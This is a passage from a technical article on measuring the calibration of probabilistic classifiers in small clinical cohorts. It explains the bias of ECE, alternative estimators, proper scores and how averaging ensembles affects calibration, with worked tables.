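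$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. With risks near 0.95 and five patients per bin, the expected ECE is only about 0.08. Lane notes the same effect in calibration plots, where the error bars are widest in the middle.

ECE therefore favours methods that predict extreme probabilities when the bins are small. Suppose half the patients in a cohort are sick and two methods are both perfectly calibrated. One predicts a risk near 0.5 for every patient, and the other predicts a risk near 0.05 for half of them and near 0.95 for the rest. With five patients per bin, the expected ECE is 0.19 for the first method and 0.08 for the second. The second method is much more useful, which AUROC already shows, but it is no better calibrated. Averaging many networks tends to move probabilities towards the middle, which raises the part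 of ECE that is due to chance for ensembles.

Equal-width bins have a partly opposite effect. A method whose probabilities cover a narrow range fills only a few bins, with more patients in each, so its calibration error estimate is less noisy. Method A fills two of the five bins and method B fills four.

These amounts are large enough to explain many published values. A perfectly calibrated method that spread its predicted risks for the Lee cohort's 17 test patients evenly between 0 and 1 would have an expected ECE of about 0.18 with five bins of three or four patients. Song and colleagues report 0.177, 0.216 and 0.217 for the three families on this cohort. These values are not evidence of miscalibration or of a difference between the methods.

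Roelofs and colleagues found the same bias in larger samples. They simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times with 200 cases and 15 equal-width bins, the most popular setting, and the ECE was consistently well above zero. The bias grew as the true calibration error shrank, so an improvement in calibration looks smaller than it is. The bias can also lead to the wrong choice of recalibration method. When three methods were compared on ten image classifiers, the best method by ordinary ECE matched the best by a more careful estimate for only three of the classifiers.

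The effect of chance on ECE also varies from sample to sample. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew 100 subsets of each of five sizes from a language model's 771 test sentences, and ECE varied far more among subsets of 50 than among subsets of 500. ECE would probably vary more among independent samples of 500, since the subsets of that size shared most of their sentences.

### Wide bins and slow convergence

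Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. With two equal-width bins, all ten of method A's predictions are in the lower one. Their average is 0.33 and the prevalence is 0.40, so the ECE is only 0.070. All three patients with predictions near 0.46 were sick, but only one of the other seven was. In the wide bin, predictions that are too low for some patients cancel predictions that are too high for others.

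ECE can thus be too high or too low, and its size alone does not tell a reader which. Futami and Fujisawa derive an upper limit on the expected error from both sources. For equal-width bins it is

$$\frac{1+L}{K}+\sqrt{\frac{2K\log 2}{n}},$$

where $L$ limits how steeply the true risk can change with the prediction. The first term is the error from wide bins and falls with $K$. The second is the error from having few patients and rises with $K$. The sum is smallest when $K$ grows in proportion to the cube root of $n$, and the error then shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$. Halving it takes eight times as many patients.

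The limit is useless as a guarantee in a small cohort. With 100 patients and $L=1$, even the best number of bins gives a limit of 0.57. The cube root of the number of patients is still a sensible guide to how the number of bins should grow. Using it directly gives about four bins for 50 patients, six for 200 and ten for 1,000.

Bins with equal numbers of patients are usually better than bins of equal width. In simulations based on real image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues found equal-count bins consistently less biased, because equal-width bins put most cases into one bin and left others nearly empty. They also propose a "sweep" method that chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as the share of positive cases never falls from one bin to the next. For both A and B, the method stops at three bins, of three, three and four patients.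 With absolute gaps, the ECE is then 0.204 for A and 0.048 for B.

Better binning cannot make up for a small sample. In one simulation, with fewer than 500 cases, miscalibration could be detected reliably only if it exceeded 10 percentage points. Detecting a miscalibration of 2 points took more than 10,000 cases.

### Debiased estimates and confidence intervals

The noise is easiest to remove from the squared version of ECE. A patient's error is $u_i=y_i-p_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. Squaring the average error in a bin multiplies each patient's error by itself, and those products are positive even under perfect calibration. The product of two different patients' errors doesn't have this bias. If both patients have a predicted risk of 0.3 and a true risk of 0.5, the expected product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which equals the squared gap between predicted and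 true risk.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, therefore use only products of different patients:

$$T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{n_k-1}\sum_{i\neq j\ \text{in bin}\ k}u_iu_j .$$

With the first set of five bins, the correction lowers the estimate from 0.100 to 0.086 for A and from 0.013 to −0.067 for B. An unbiased estimate has to be negative some of the time when the true value is zero. B's negative value means that its gaps are smaller than chance alone would usually produce.

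Their main contribution is a confidence interval that allows for the estimate varying differently for calibrated and miscalibrated methods. In simulations with 100 cases, the interval had valid coverage, while the ordinary bootstrap covered the true value far too rarely when the calibration error was small. One likely reason is that resampling adds more random variation to an estimate that chance has already inflated.

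The choice of interval affected the conclusion for a real model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. The model's estimated calibration error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model was miscalibrated, while Sun and colleagues' interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, which includes perfect calibration. Sun and colleagues' interval is more believable for a small cohort.

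### rankECE and V-ECE

Two estimators from 2026 do not use fixed bins. To compute rankECE, Chatterjee and Barber sort the patients by predicted probability, multiply each patient's error by the next patient's, and divide the sum of the products by $n$. Neighbours have nearly the same prediction, so each pair acts as a bin of two. For method A, the errors in order of increasing prediction are −0.20, −0.22, −0.25, −0.28, 0.70, −0.32, −0.35, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.52. The nine products add up to 0.248, so rankECE is 0.025. For method B, it is −0.011.

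On average, rankECE cannexceed the true squared ECE. In simulations and on product reviews classified by four language models, it was closer to the true value than binned estimates were. It comes with a test for perfect calibration, which divides $\sqrt{n}$ times the estimate by the square root of the average of $p^2(1-p)^2$. The result for A is about 0.37, below the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level, but the test is designed for large samples.

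rankECE removes the upward bias but not the noise. The general guarantee for 100 patients is that the estimate will be within about 0.31 of its expected value 95% of the time. That is very wide, since a squared ECE of 0.01 already corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points. Chatterjee and Barber also restate a known result that no estimator can be accurate for every possible method, however many patients there are, because the true risk could jump up and down between neighbouring predictions. All these estimators assume that it doesn't.

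*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-validation to estimate the ECE with absolute gaps. The researcher fits a recalibration function on four fifths of the test patients and applies it to the rest. Each held-out patient, with outcome $y$ and predicted probability $p$, contributes $y-p$ if the function would raise the prediction and $p-y$ if it would lower it. The average of these values is the estimate. The function affects the estimate only through the direction in which it moves each prediction, so a rough function is often good enough. A bad function lowers the estimate and can inflate it only by chance.

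To test V-ECE, Berta and colleagues took real classifiers' predictions and drew new outcomes from known risks. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated the ECE in 69% to 98% of the draws, while the cross-validated versions did so in 13% to 34%. V-ECE can also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which helps when choosing a recalibration method.

There are two reasons not to rely on V-ECE for a small comparison. First, the smallest test set in these experiments had 915 cases, while a cohort of 50 would leave only 40 patients to fit each recalibration function. Second, someone comparing methods mainly wants to rank them, and the older estimators did better than V-ECE when Berta and colleagues ranked eight models by this kind of calibration error on two-class data.

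### Average risk, intercept and slope

A small cohort can support simpler calibration checks, the simplest being whether the method predicts the right number of sick patients. Four patients were sick, while A's ten probabilities add up to 3.30 and B's to 3.98. The ratio of observed to expected cases is therefore 1.21 for A and 1.01 for B. A ratio above 1 means that the method underestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues report a ratio of 1.23 for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, which means there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted.

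The calibration intercept and slope come from the logistic regression used for recalibration, but here they only describe the errors. With $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the two models are

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)}=a+z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)}=c+bz .$$

The ideal calibration intercept $a$ is 0, and the ideal calibration slope $b$ is 1. A positive intercept means the predictions are too low on average. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, as they usually are after overfitting, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

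| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept $a$ | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Slope $b$ | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Approximate 95% interval for $b$ | −1 to 14 | −0.2 to 2.6 |

A's slope shows that its probabilities are much too close together, which a single ECE value could not reveal. But with only ten patients, even a slope of 6.4 is compatible with 1. Some software reports $c$ as the intercept. For A, $c$ is 3.9 and doesn't measure the average error, so it's worth checking which model the software fits.

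People easily misread the calibration slope. *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires*, a study of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease, reports a slope of 1.18 and an intercept of 0.03 for 105 test patients. It rightly calls these estimates imprecise, but it links slopes above 1 to slight overfitting, although overfitting normally pushes the slope below 1.

### Smoothed calibration plots

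A calibration plot shows the observed share of sick patients against the predicted risk, either as one point per bin or as a smooth curve fitted to the individual outcomes. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. ADNEX's curve was almost entirely above it, so the model underestimated women's risk at nearly every level. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between the predictions and the smooth curve, so it is like an ECE without bins. Its value depends on how much the curve is smoothed. In small cohorts it is probably too high for the same reason as ECE, because the curve also follows chance variation in the outcomes.

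A reliable calibration curve needs many patients. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) mention a suggested minimum of 200 with the disease and 200 without, and accept reporting only the calibration intercept and slope for small datasets. They advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups patients. The test has little power in small samples, so a non-significant result is poor evidence of good calibration.

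### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, $(p-y)^2$. It is 0.182 for A and 0.131 for B. Log loss is the average negative log of the probability assigned to the observed outcome. It is 0.544 for A and 0.410 for B. Lower is better for both, and neither needs bins. Because each is an average over patients, a small cohort makes them noisy but does not bias them upwards.

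Both are proper scores, which means that the true probabilities give the best expected value. A useless method can, however, have a perfect ECE. The method that gives all ten patients a probability of 0.40 puts them in one bin and has an ECE of zero.

| | Method A | Method B | 0.40 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, five equal-width bins | 0.254 | 0.108 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.917 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
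| Brier score | 0.182 | 0.131 | 0.240 |
| Log loss | 0.544 | 0.410 | 0.673 |

In a new cohort, such a method would predict the prevalence of its training data for every patient. Its ECE would then be the difference between that prevalence and the new cohort's, which is often only a few percentage points. A comparison based on ECE alone could easily rank this method first.

The Brier score of this constant prediction is $\pi(1-\pi)$ at prevalence $\pi$, which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%. A Brier score of 0.10 is therefore much better than the constant prediction at 50% prevalence but slightly worse at 10%. The scaled Brier score adjusts for prevalence by subtracting from one the ratio of the method's score to the constant prediction's score. It is 0.24 for A and 0.45 for B.

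Comparing a model's Brier score with the score from predicting the prevalence for every patient can change how a result looks. *An interpretable machine learning model for MRI-based morphological classification*, a small study of slipped discs, reports a Brier score of 0.218 at a prevalence of 74.1%. Predicting 74.1% for everyone would have scored better, at 0.192. The model's probabilities were too low on average, quite possibly because the study weighted both classes equally during training. The model may still rank patients well, but its probabilities need recalibration.

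Log loss penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. If B had given patient 4, who is sick, a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.20, its Brier score would have risen from 0.131 to 0.167, still better than A's. Its log loss would have risen from 0.410 to 0.939, worse than predicting 0.40 for everyone. Isotonic regression can produce a probability of exactly zero, which makes log loss infinite if the patient is sick. Researchers usually prevent this by limiting probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999. The paper should report these limits because they can determine which classifier scores better.

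Both scores also reward discrimination. Van Calster and colleagues find them useful for comparing models on the same patients but often less informative than separate measures of discrimination and calibration. When a cohort is too small to measure calibration separately, it is safer to compare models on a proper score.

### A simulated reference value

Anyone who reports ECE for a small cohort should also report the ECE that a perfectly calibrated method would get with the same predictions. The simulation takes a few lines of code:

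1. Keep each patient's predicted probability and the rule for making bins.
2. Draw a new outcome for each patient, sick with exactly the predicted probability.
3. Compute ECE from the new outcomes.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and report the mean and the share of simulated values at least as high as the real one.

This is a simple form of what Lane calls consistency resampling, which draws new outcomes from an assumed calibration curve, in this case the diagonal.

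For ten patients, we can calculate the reference values exactly. In the first set of five bins, they are 0.166 for A and 0.201 for B. A's ECE of 0.254 is higher than its reference, but a perfectly calibrated method with A's predictions would have an ECE at least that high 17% of the time. B's ECE of 0.108 is about half its reference. So although A's ECE is more than twice B's, the data give no good evidence that either method is miscalibrated.

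Each method needs its own reference, because the reference value depends on the method's predicted probabilities. Subtracting the reference from the ECE overcorrects when a method is badly calibrated, because the ECE's upward bias is then smaller.

A perfectly calibrated method with evenly spread predicted risks would have an ECE of about 0.08 in ten bins on Song and colleagues' 152 pooled test patients. The Bayesian network's ECE of 0.157 and the ensemble's 0.160 suggest some real miscalibration, and dropout's 0.276 suggests more. The difference of 0.003 between the first two is far too small to interpret.

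### What to report for 50, 200 and 1,000 patients

The table shows how precise each measure is for a perfectly calibrated method whose predicted risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ECE columns assume bins with equal numbers of patients.

| Patients | Expected ECE, five bins | Expected ECE, ten bins | 95% margin for average risk minus prevalence | 95% margin for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
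| 50 | 0.10 | 0.14 | ±0.11 | ±0.60 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.07 | ±0.06 | ±0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | ±0.03 | ±0.13 |

With 50 patients, a study should mainly report the Brier score and log loss, each next to the score from predicting the prevalence for every patient. It should also report the average predicted risk and the prevalence, with an interval for the difference. The calibration slope can reveal only severe problems, such as a value below 0.4. ECE is best left out. If a journal or an earlier study makes it necessary, the study should at minimum use four or five equal-count bins and include the simulated reference, and it should not rank methods by ECE.

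**With 200 patients**, the calibration intercept and slope are informative enough to report with their intervals. A smoothed plot with a confidence band can show large errors, although the cohort is still well short of 200 patients in each class. ECE from about six equal-count bins is reasonable to report next to its reference, and Sun and colleagues' interval is a better choice for it than a bootstrap.

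**With 1,000 patients**, the smoothed plot can be the main result if at least 200 patients have the disease and at least 200 do not. About ten equal-count bins are enough for ECE, and V-ECE or rankECE can help check whether the value is mostly bias. A difference of 0.01 between two methods' ECEs could still be due to chance.

These sizes refer to test patients, and few of those patients will be sick if the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 5%, a cohort of 1,000 has only about 50 sick patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to have at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller class when measuring performance, and note that comparing the calibration of two models often requires more.

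## Why the best method changes with the metric

On the ten patients, method A scores better on two metrics and method B on the other two. The better value in each row is in bold.

| Metric | Method A | Method B | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | **0.917** | 0.875 | Whether patient 4 ranks above patient 7 |
| AUPRC (average precision) | **0.917** | 0.893 | The same pair |
| F1 at 0.5 | 0 | **0.750** | Whether the sick patients' probabilities reach 0.5 |
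| ECE, five equal-width bins | 0.254 | **0.108** | Mainly how far patients 1, 2 and 3 are below 1 |

A's lead in AUROC and AUPRC comes only from the order of patients 4 and 7. If B's probabilities for these two patients (0.20 and 0.25) were swapped, B would match A on both metrics. Its F1 would stay at 0.75 because both values are below 0.5, and its ECE would stay at 0.108 because both are in the same bin.

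B's lead in F1 and ECE comes from the level of its probabilities. Raising A's probabilities for patients 1, 2 and 3 to match B's would change A's F1 and ECE but not its ranking of the patients. The ECE gap may also be partly due to chance.

### Order, level and cut-off

| Change to a method's probabilities | AUROC and AUPRC | F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving all of them | No change | Changes if anyone crosses 0.5 | Usually changes |
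| Temperature scaling | No change | No change | Usually changes |
| Swapping a sick and a healthy patient in the same bin, on the same side of 0.5 | Change | No change | No change |
| Rounding to one decimal place | Can change, through ties | Can change | Usually changes |
| Giving everyone the prevalence | Fall to chance level | Flags everyone or nobody | Falls to zero |

Halving and temperature scaling are strictly increasing transformations, so a patient with a higher probability than another still has a higher one afterwards. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that any recalibration that never reverses the order leaves the ROC curve unchanged, apart from ties. This is because every cut-off on the new probabilities flags the same patients as some cut-off on the old ones. Such a recalibration can therefore change which cut-off gives a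 method its best F1, but it cannot raise that F1.

The same paper splits a method's expected Brier score into three parts. Let $p$ be the predicted probability, $c$ the true frequency of disease among patients who get that prediction, and $q$ the true risk given everything in the patient's data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(c-q)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[q(1-q)\big].$$

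The term with $p-c$ is miscalibration. The term with $c-q$ is information that the method lost by giving the same probability to patients with different risks. The last term is uncertainty that no method could remove with these data. Suppose half the patients have a true risk of 0.9 and half have a true risk of 0.1:

| Predictions | Miscalibration | Lost information | Unavoidable | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
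|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Recalibration could change predicted probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1 and remove all the miscalibration, but it cannot separate patients who were all given 0.5. A poor ECE with a good AUROC is therefore a much smaller problem than the reverse, provided there are enough patients to fit the recalibration.

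### Recalibrating method A

The next table shows method A after several kinds of recalibration. Each one is fitted on the same ten patients, which makes the results look better than they should, but the arithmetic is easy to follow.

| Recalibration of A | AUROC | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.254 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.253 |
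| Intercept only | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.857 | 0.192 |
| Logistic, slope and intercept | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.857 | 0.159 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.958 | 0.917 | 0.857 | 0 |

Temperature scaling barely helps because it never changes the sign of a logit, so it cannot move a probability across 0.5. All of A's probabilities are below 0.5, so a temperature can only lower them all towards 0 or raise them all towards 0.5. The probabilities should be lower for the six healthy patients and patient 4, but much higher for patients 1, 2 and 3. The best compromise is a temperature of 0.62, which lowers patient 1's probability from 0.48 to 0.47.

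An intercept moves every logit by the same amount. Adding 0.32, the calibration intercept for A, raises the predicted probabilities for patients 1, 2 and 3 to 0.56, 0.54 and 0.52. Patient 5, the highest-scoring healthy patient, rises only to 0.43. F1 rises from 0 to 0.857, although the ranking does not change. Full logistic recalibration gives the same F1, but it puts patient 5 at 0.4995, just below the 0.5 threshold. Recalibrating B in the same way leaves its F1 at 0.75, so the best method on F1 changes from B to A.

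Isotonic regression raises A's AUROC by creating ties, as it did for B. It gives patients 4, 5 and 6 the same probability of one third, which turns A's two wrongly ranked pairs into ties. The perfect ECE is uninformative here because the step function reproduces the outcome rates of the patients used to fit it.

Recalibration normally leaves AUROC unchanged, but there are two exceptions. Logistic recalibration preserves the ranking only if its fitted slope is positive. With a weak method and twenty recalibration patients, the slope can easily be negative, which reverses the ranking. In cross-validation, each fold has its own recalibration function, so the AUROC of the pooled folds can change even when the order within each fold stays the same.

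### Averaging calibrated networks

All three families average the probabilities from several draws, and this averaging, known as a linear pool, can improve discrimination while making calibration worse. Ranjan and Gneiting showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) showed in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that the average is too cautious.

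For example, suppose two networks assess the same 1,000 patients, half of whom are sick, and each network gives every patient a probability of being sick of either 0.8 or 0.2. Both networks are perfectly calibrated, and within each group, sick or healthy, one network's mistakes are independent of the other's.

| The two networks' probabilities | Patients | Sick | Share sick | Average probability |
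|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 340 | 320 | 94% | 0.8 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 320 | 160 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 340 | 20 | 6% | 0.2 |

When both networks give 0.8, the patient has two independent signs of disease and the true risk is 94%, but the average is still 0.8. When the networks disagree, the average of 0.5 is correct, so all the under-confidence is among patients on whom they agree. AUROC rises from 0.80 for one network to 0.90 for the average, and the Brier score improves from 0.160 to 0.131, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.096. The averaged method has gained information that its probabilities don't yet fully reflect, which could be mistaken in a table of results for a trade-off between discrimination and calibration.

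*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, describes the same mechanism in a real ensemble. Averaging made the predictions in each bin more accurate but kept their confidence from rising to match. The study notes that this can affect any method that gains accuracy by averaging probabilities, including variational Bayesian networks.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give an exact formula for two-class problems. They compare a method's Brier score with the score that it would get if its probabilities were right:

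$$\text{DC}(p)=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2-p(1-p)\big].$$

DC stands for deviation from calibration. It is positive for an over-confident method, negative for an under-confident one and zero for a calibrated one. With equal weights, their formula for the average $\bar p$ of $T$ draws becomes

$$\text{DC}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{DC}(p_t)-2\,\mathbb{E}[v],$$

where $v$ is the variance of the draws for one patient. In the example, $v$ is 0.09 for the 32% of patients on whom the networks differ and zero for the rest. The average therefore has a DC of 0 − 2 × 0.0288 = −0.058. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) reaches a matching result in a more general setting, where disagreement between the forecasts again determines how under-confident the average is.

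### When the members are over-confident

The same subtraction helps if the networks start out over-confident. Suppose they give 0.94 and 0.06 to the patients who got 0.8 and 0.2 before. Each network is still right about 80% of the time, so its ECE is now 0.14. The average of the two is perfectly calibrated, because 94% of the patients are sick when both networks give 0.94, and half are sick when the networks differ and the average is 0.5.

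| | ECE of each network | ECE of the average | AUROC of each network | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated networks | 0 | 0.096 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Over-confident networks | 0.141 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The numbers work out exactly because a probability of 0.94 has twice the logit of 0.8. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that averaging logits, as Song and colleagues did for their ensemble, is correct when two sources both double their log-odds. In this example, averaging probabilities gives the same answer. Real networks are unlikely to be over-confident by exactly this much.

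Rahaman and Thiery found both outcomes with the same ensemble, trained on photographs in 100 classes:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Average first, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

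Averaging over-confident networks improved ECE. Calibrating each network before averaging made ECE six times worse than for the single networks, although accuracy rose by the same amount either way. Averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the result worked best.

The order of averaging and temperature scaling also matters for the other metrics. Scaling the average is a strictly increasing transformation, so AUROC and AUPRC stay the same and no patient's probability crosses 0.5. Scaling each network first doesn't guarantee this, and Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) note in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* that it can even change the predicted class. For example, if three networks give a patient probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.35, the average is 0.53. Scaling each network with a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.99, 0.22 and 0.22, and the average drops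 to 0.48. The patient is no longer flagged, although no single network's probability crossed 0.5.

The evidence for adding temperature scaling to an ensemble is mixed. Fredsgaard and Schmidt fitted one shared temperature to the whole ensemble, which improved ECE on three tasks but could make it worse on a fourth. The fourth task had the least data, with 3,288 training examples, and was the only binary task, so it is the closest of the four to a clinical cohort. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that plain averaging improved calibration more consistently than temperature scaling. A small validation set makes the temperature uncertain, which may explain some of the disagreement.

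### How much each family's draws disagree

Researchers can calculate the term $2\,\mathbb{E}[v]$ from the saved draws without the diagnoses, so even in a tiny cohort they can check how strongly averaging pushes a method towards caution. A patient with draws of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 has a variance of 0.08 and contributes 0.16 before the average over patients, while one with draws between 0.48 and 0.52 contributes almost nothing.

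Deep ensembles usually disagree most, because each member is a separately trained network. In Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, the comparison includes BatchEnsemble, a cheaper ensemble whose members share most of their weights. All the methods used the same type of network and the same photographs in ten classes:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Disagreement between draws |
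|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.037 |

More disagreement among members went with better calibration here, as one would expect if the single network was over-confident. BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical, so averaging them changed almost nothing. The same can happen with dropout at a low rate. *Forecast combinations*, a 2022 review of fifty years of research, notes that the average of over-confident forecasts can remain over-confident when the forecasts differ little.

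With dropout, the developer can directly change how much the draws disagree. When Saran and colleagues lowered the dropout rate at prediction time from 0.30 to 0.15 on the same trained cell-type classifiers, the median standard deviation of the draws fell from 0.18 to 0.08, while accuracy stayed at 99%.

In a Bayesian network, the disagreement depends on how wide the learned weight distributions are. If training makes them very narrow, the network behaves like a single network but takes more computation. If they are wide, averaging can make it as cautious as an ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery tested dropout and SWAG, another approximate Bayesian method, on networks trained with mixup. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels, and tends to make networks under-confident. Averaging raised ECE for both methods on both datasets, for example from 0.049 to 0.091 for dropout on the 100-class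 photographs.

Adding members can also make ECE and the Brier score move in opposite directions. With 1,000 labelled images and mixup, Rahaman and Thiery got these results for a plain ensemble:

| Networks averaged | 1 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.073 | 0.124 | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Brier score | 0.464 | 0.440 | 0.435 | 0.432 |

Choosing the ensemble's size by ECE would mean using a single network, although the Brier score was best with fifteen. Fitting a temperature to the ensemble's averaged predictions lowered ECE to about 0.03 and improved the Brier score further. The fit used only 50 validation images, which is encouraging for small studies, but the test set was far larger than those in small clinical studies.

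### Two comparisons with opposite results

The genomics study by Saran and colleagues includes a case of under-confidence. The task was to identify four types of bone marrow cell from gene activity, which another model had condensed into 20 numbers per cell. The balanced dataset had 18,000 cells, split 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. The researchers trained the methods until their accuracy was similar and repeated everything with five random seeds.

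| Balanced cell data | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.004 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.090 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.237 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, so the differences in ECE come from how high the predicted probabilities are. The ensemble was right 99% of the time with an average confidence of 75%, and this gap of 0.24 accounts for its whole ECE. It also had the worst log loss and Brier score. Saran and colleagues explain that the ensemble's ten members assigned different probabilities to cells they all classified correctly, and give the same explanation for dropout.

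That explanation is probably incomplete. If ten networks all choose the same cell type, the ensemble's confidence in it is the mean of their ten confidences. The networks' own confidence in those cells must therefore have averaged about 75%, so they were under-confident before the averaging. Comparing the ECE of single members with that of the ensemble would show how much of the error came from averaging.

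The problem was also specific to the cell data. All three families had an ECE between 0.01 and 0.05 on single-label DNA and RNA sequence tasks. The study used 10,800 training cells and 3,600 test cells, which makes it much larger than the usual clinical comparison. Its ECE values are reliable as measurements, but a network trained on eighty patients could easily be over-confident instead.

The skin lesion study, *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, reports the opposite result for ensembles. It used 88,803 labelled images from many sources, including 5,920 for testing. In separate tasks, the networks told malignant from non-malignant lesions and sorted lesions into five diagnostic groups. Dropout used five passes, and the ensemble had five members. Flipout is a way of training a variational Bayesian network.

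| | Accuracy, malignant or not | ECE | Accuracy, five groups | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.911 | 0.035 | 0.870 | 0.059 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | **0.927** | 0.043 | **0.902** | 0.059 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.926 | **0.013** | 0.887 | **0.019** |
| Flipout | 0.868 | 0.020 | 0.763 | 0.057 |

Dropout was slightly more accurate on both tasks, but the ensemble's ECE was about a third of dropout's. On the malignancy task, the accuracy difference was 0.001, or about six images, so the two methods were effectively tied. On the five-group task, dropout classified about 90 more images correctly. Ranking by accuracy therefore favors dropout, but someone who needed usable probabilities without recalibration would choose the ensemble.

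Flipout had the lowest accuracy of all the methods, but its ECE on the malignancy task was half of dropout's. Its draws were almost identical, and disagreement between them accounted for less than 0.1% of its uncertainty. Two very different methods in this table therefore had a low ECE, but only one of them was good at recognising lesions.

The two studies' results are consistent if the single networks erred in different directions. The ensemble members in the genomics study were under-confident, so averaging could not have helped their calibration. The plain network in the skin lesion study was probably over-confident, so averaging five separate networks would bring confidence closer to accuracy. ECE discards the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it cannot distinguish under-confidence from over-confidence. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy shows the direction, as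 does the calibration slope.

Single networks trained on small clinical cohorts are likely to be over-confident. Rahaman and Thiery found an expected calibration error of 0.207 for a single network trained on 1,000 images without mixup. An ensemble is therefore a reasonable first choice for calibration when training data are scarce, but heavy regularisation or calibrating the members separately can make it less well calibrated than a single network.

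### From the pattern to the next check

In Song and colleagues' pooled results, dropout had the best F1 of the three families, at 0.634, but the worst AUROC, AUPRC and ECE. Its ranking was weaker, so its F1 advantage most likely came from where its probabilities fell relative to the cut-off. If dropout generally gave higher probabilities, it would flag more patients and find more of the positive cases. Counting the patients each method flagged would show whether this happened, and calculating F1 at a cut-off tuned on validation patients would show whether the advantage remains.

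The table lists this and other common patterns. In a small cohort, chance can produce any of them, so the suggested causes are hypotheses to check.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Good AUROC and AUPRC, F1 near zero, high ECE | Probabilities are too low, as for method A | Compare the average prediction with the prevalence, then try logistic recalibration |
| Better AUROC and AUPRC than a single network, but worse ECE | Averaging has made the method under-confident | Look for a calibration slope above 1, compare single members with the average, and fit a temperature after averaging |
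| Best ECE, AUROC near 0.5 | Predictions are all close to the prevalence | Compare the Brier score with that of a constant prediction |
| Best F1, but lower AUROC and AUPRC | The cut-off happens to suit this method | Count the flagged patients and compare F1 at tuned cut-offs |
| Similar AUROC, different AUPRC | The methods make mistakes at different places in the ranking | Inspect the highest-ranked healthy patients and their diagnoses |
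| Similar AUROC, AUPRC and F1, different ECE | The probabilities have different levels, or the bins are too small | Compare each ECE with its simulated reference, then compare log loss |
| AUROC changes after recalibration | Ties, a negative slope, separate functions for each fold, or scaling before averaging | Count distinct probabilities and compare the patient order before and after |
| All four metrics close to those of a plain network | The draws are nearly identical | Calculate the variance of each patient's draws |

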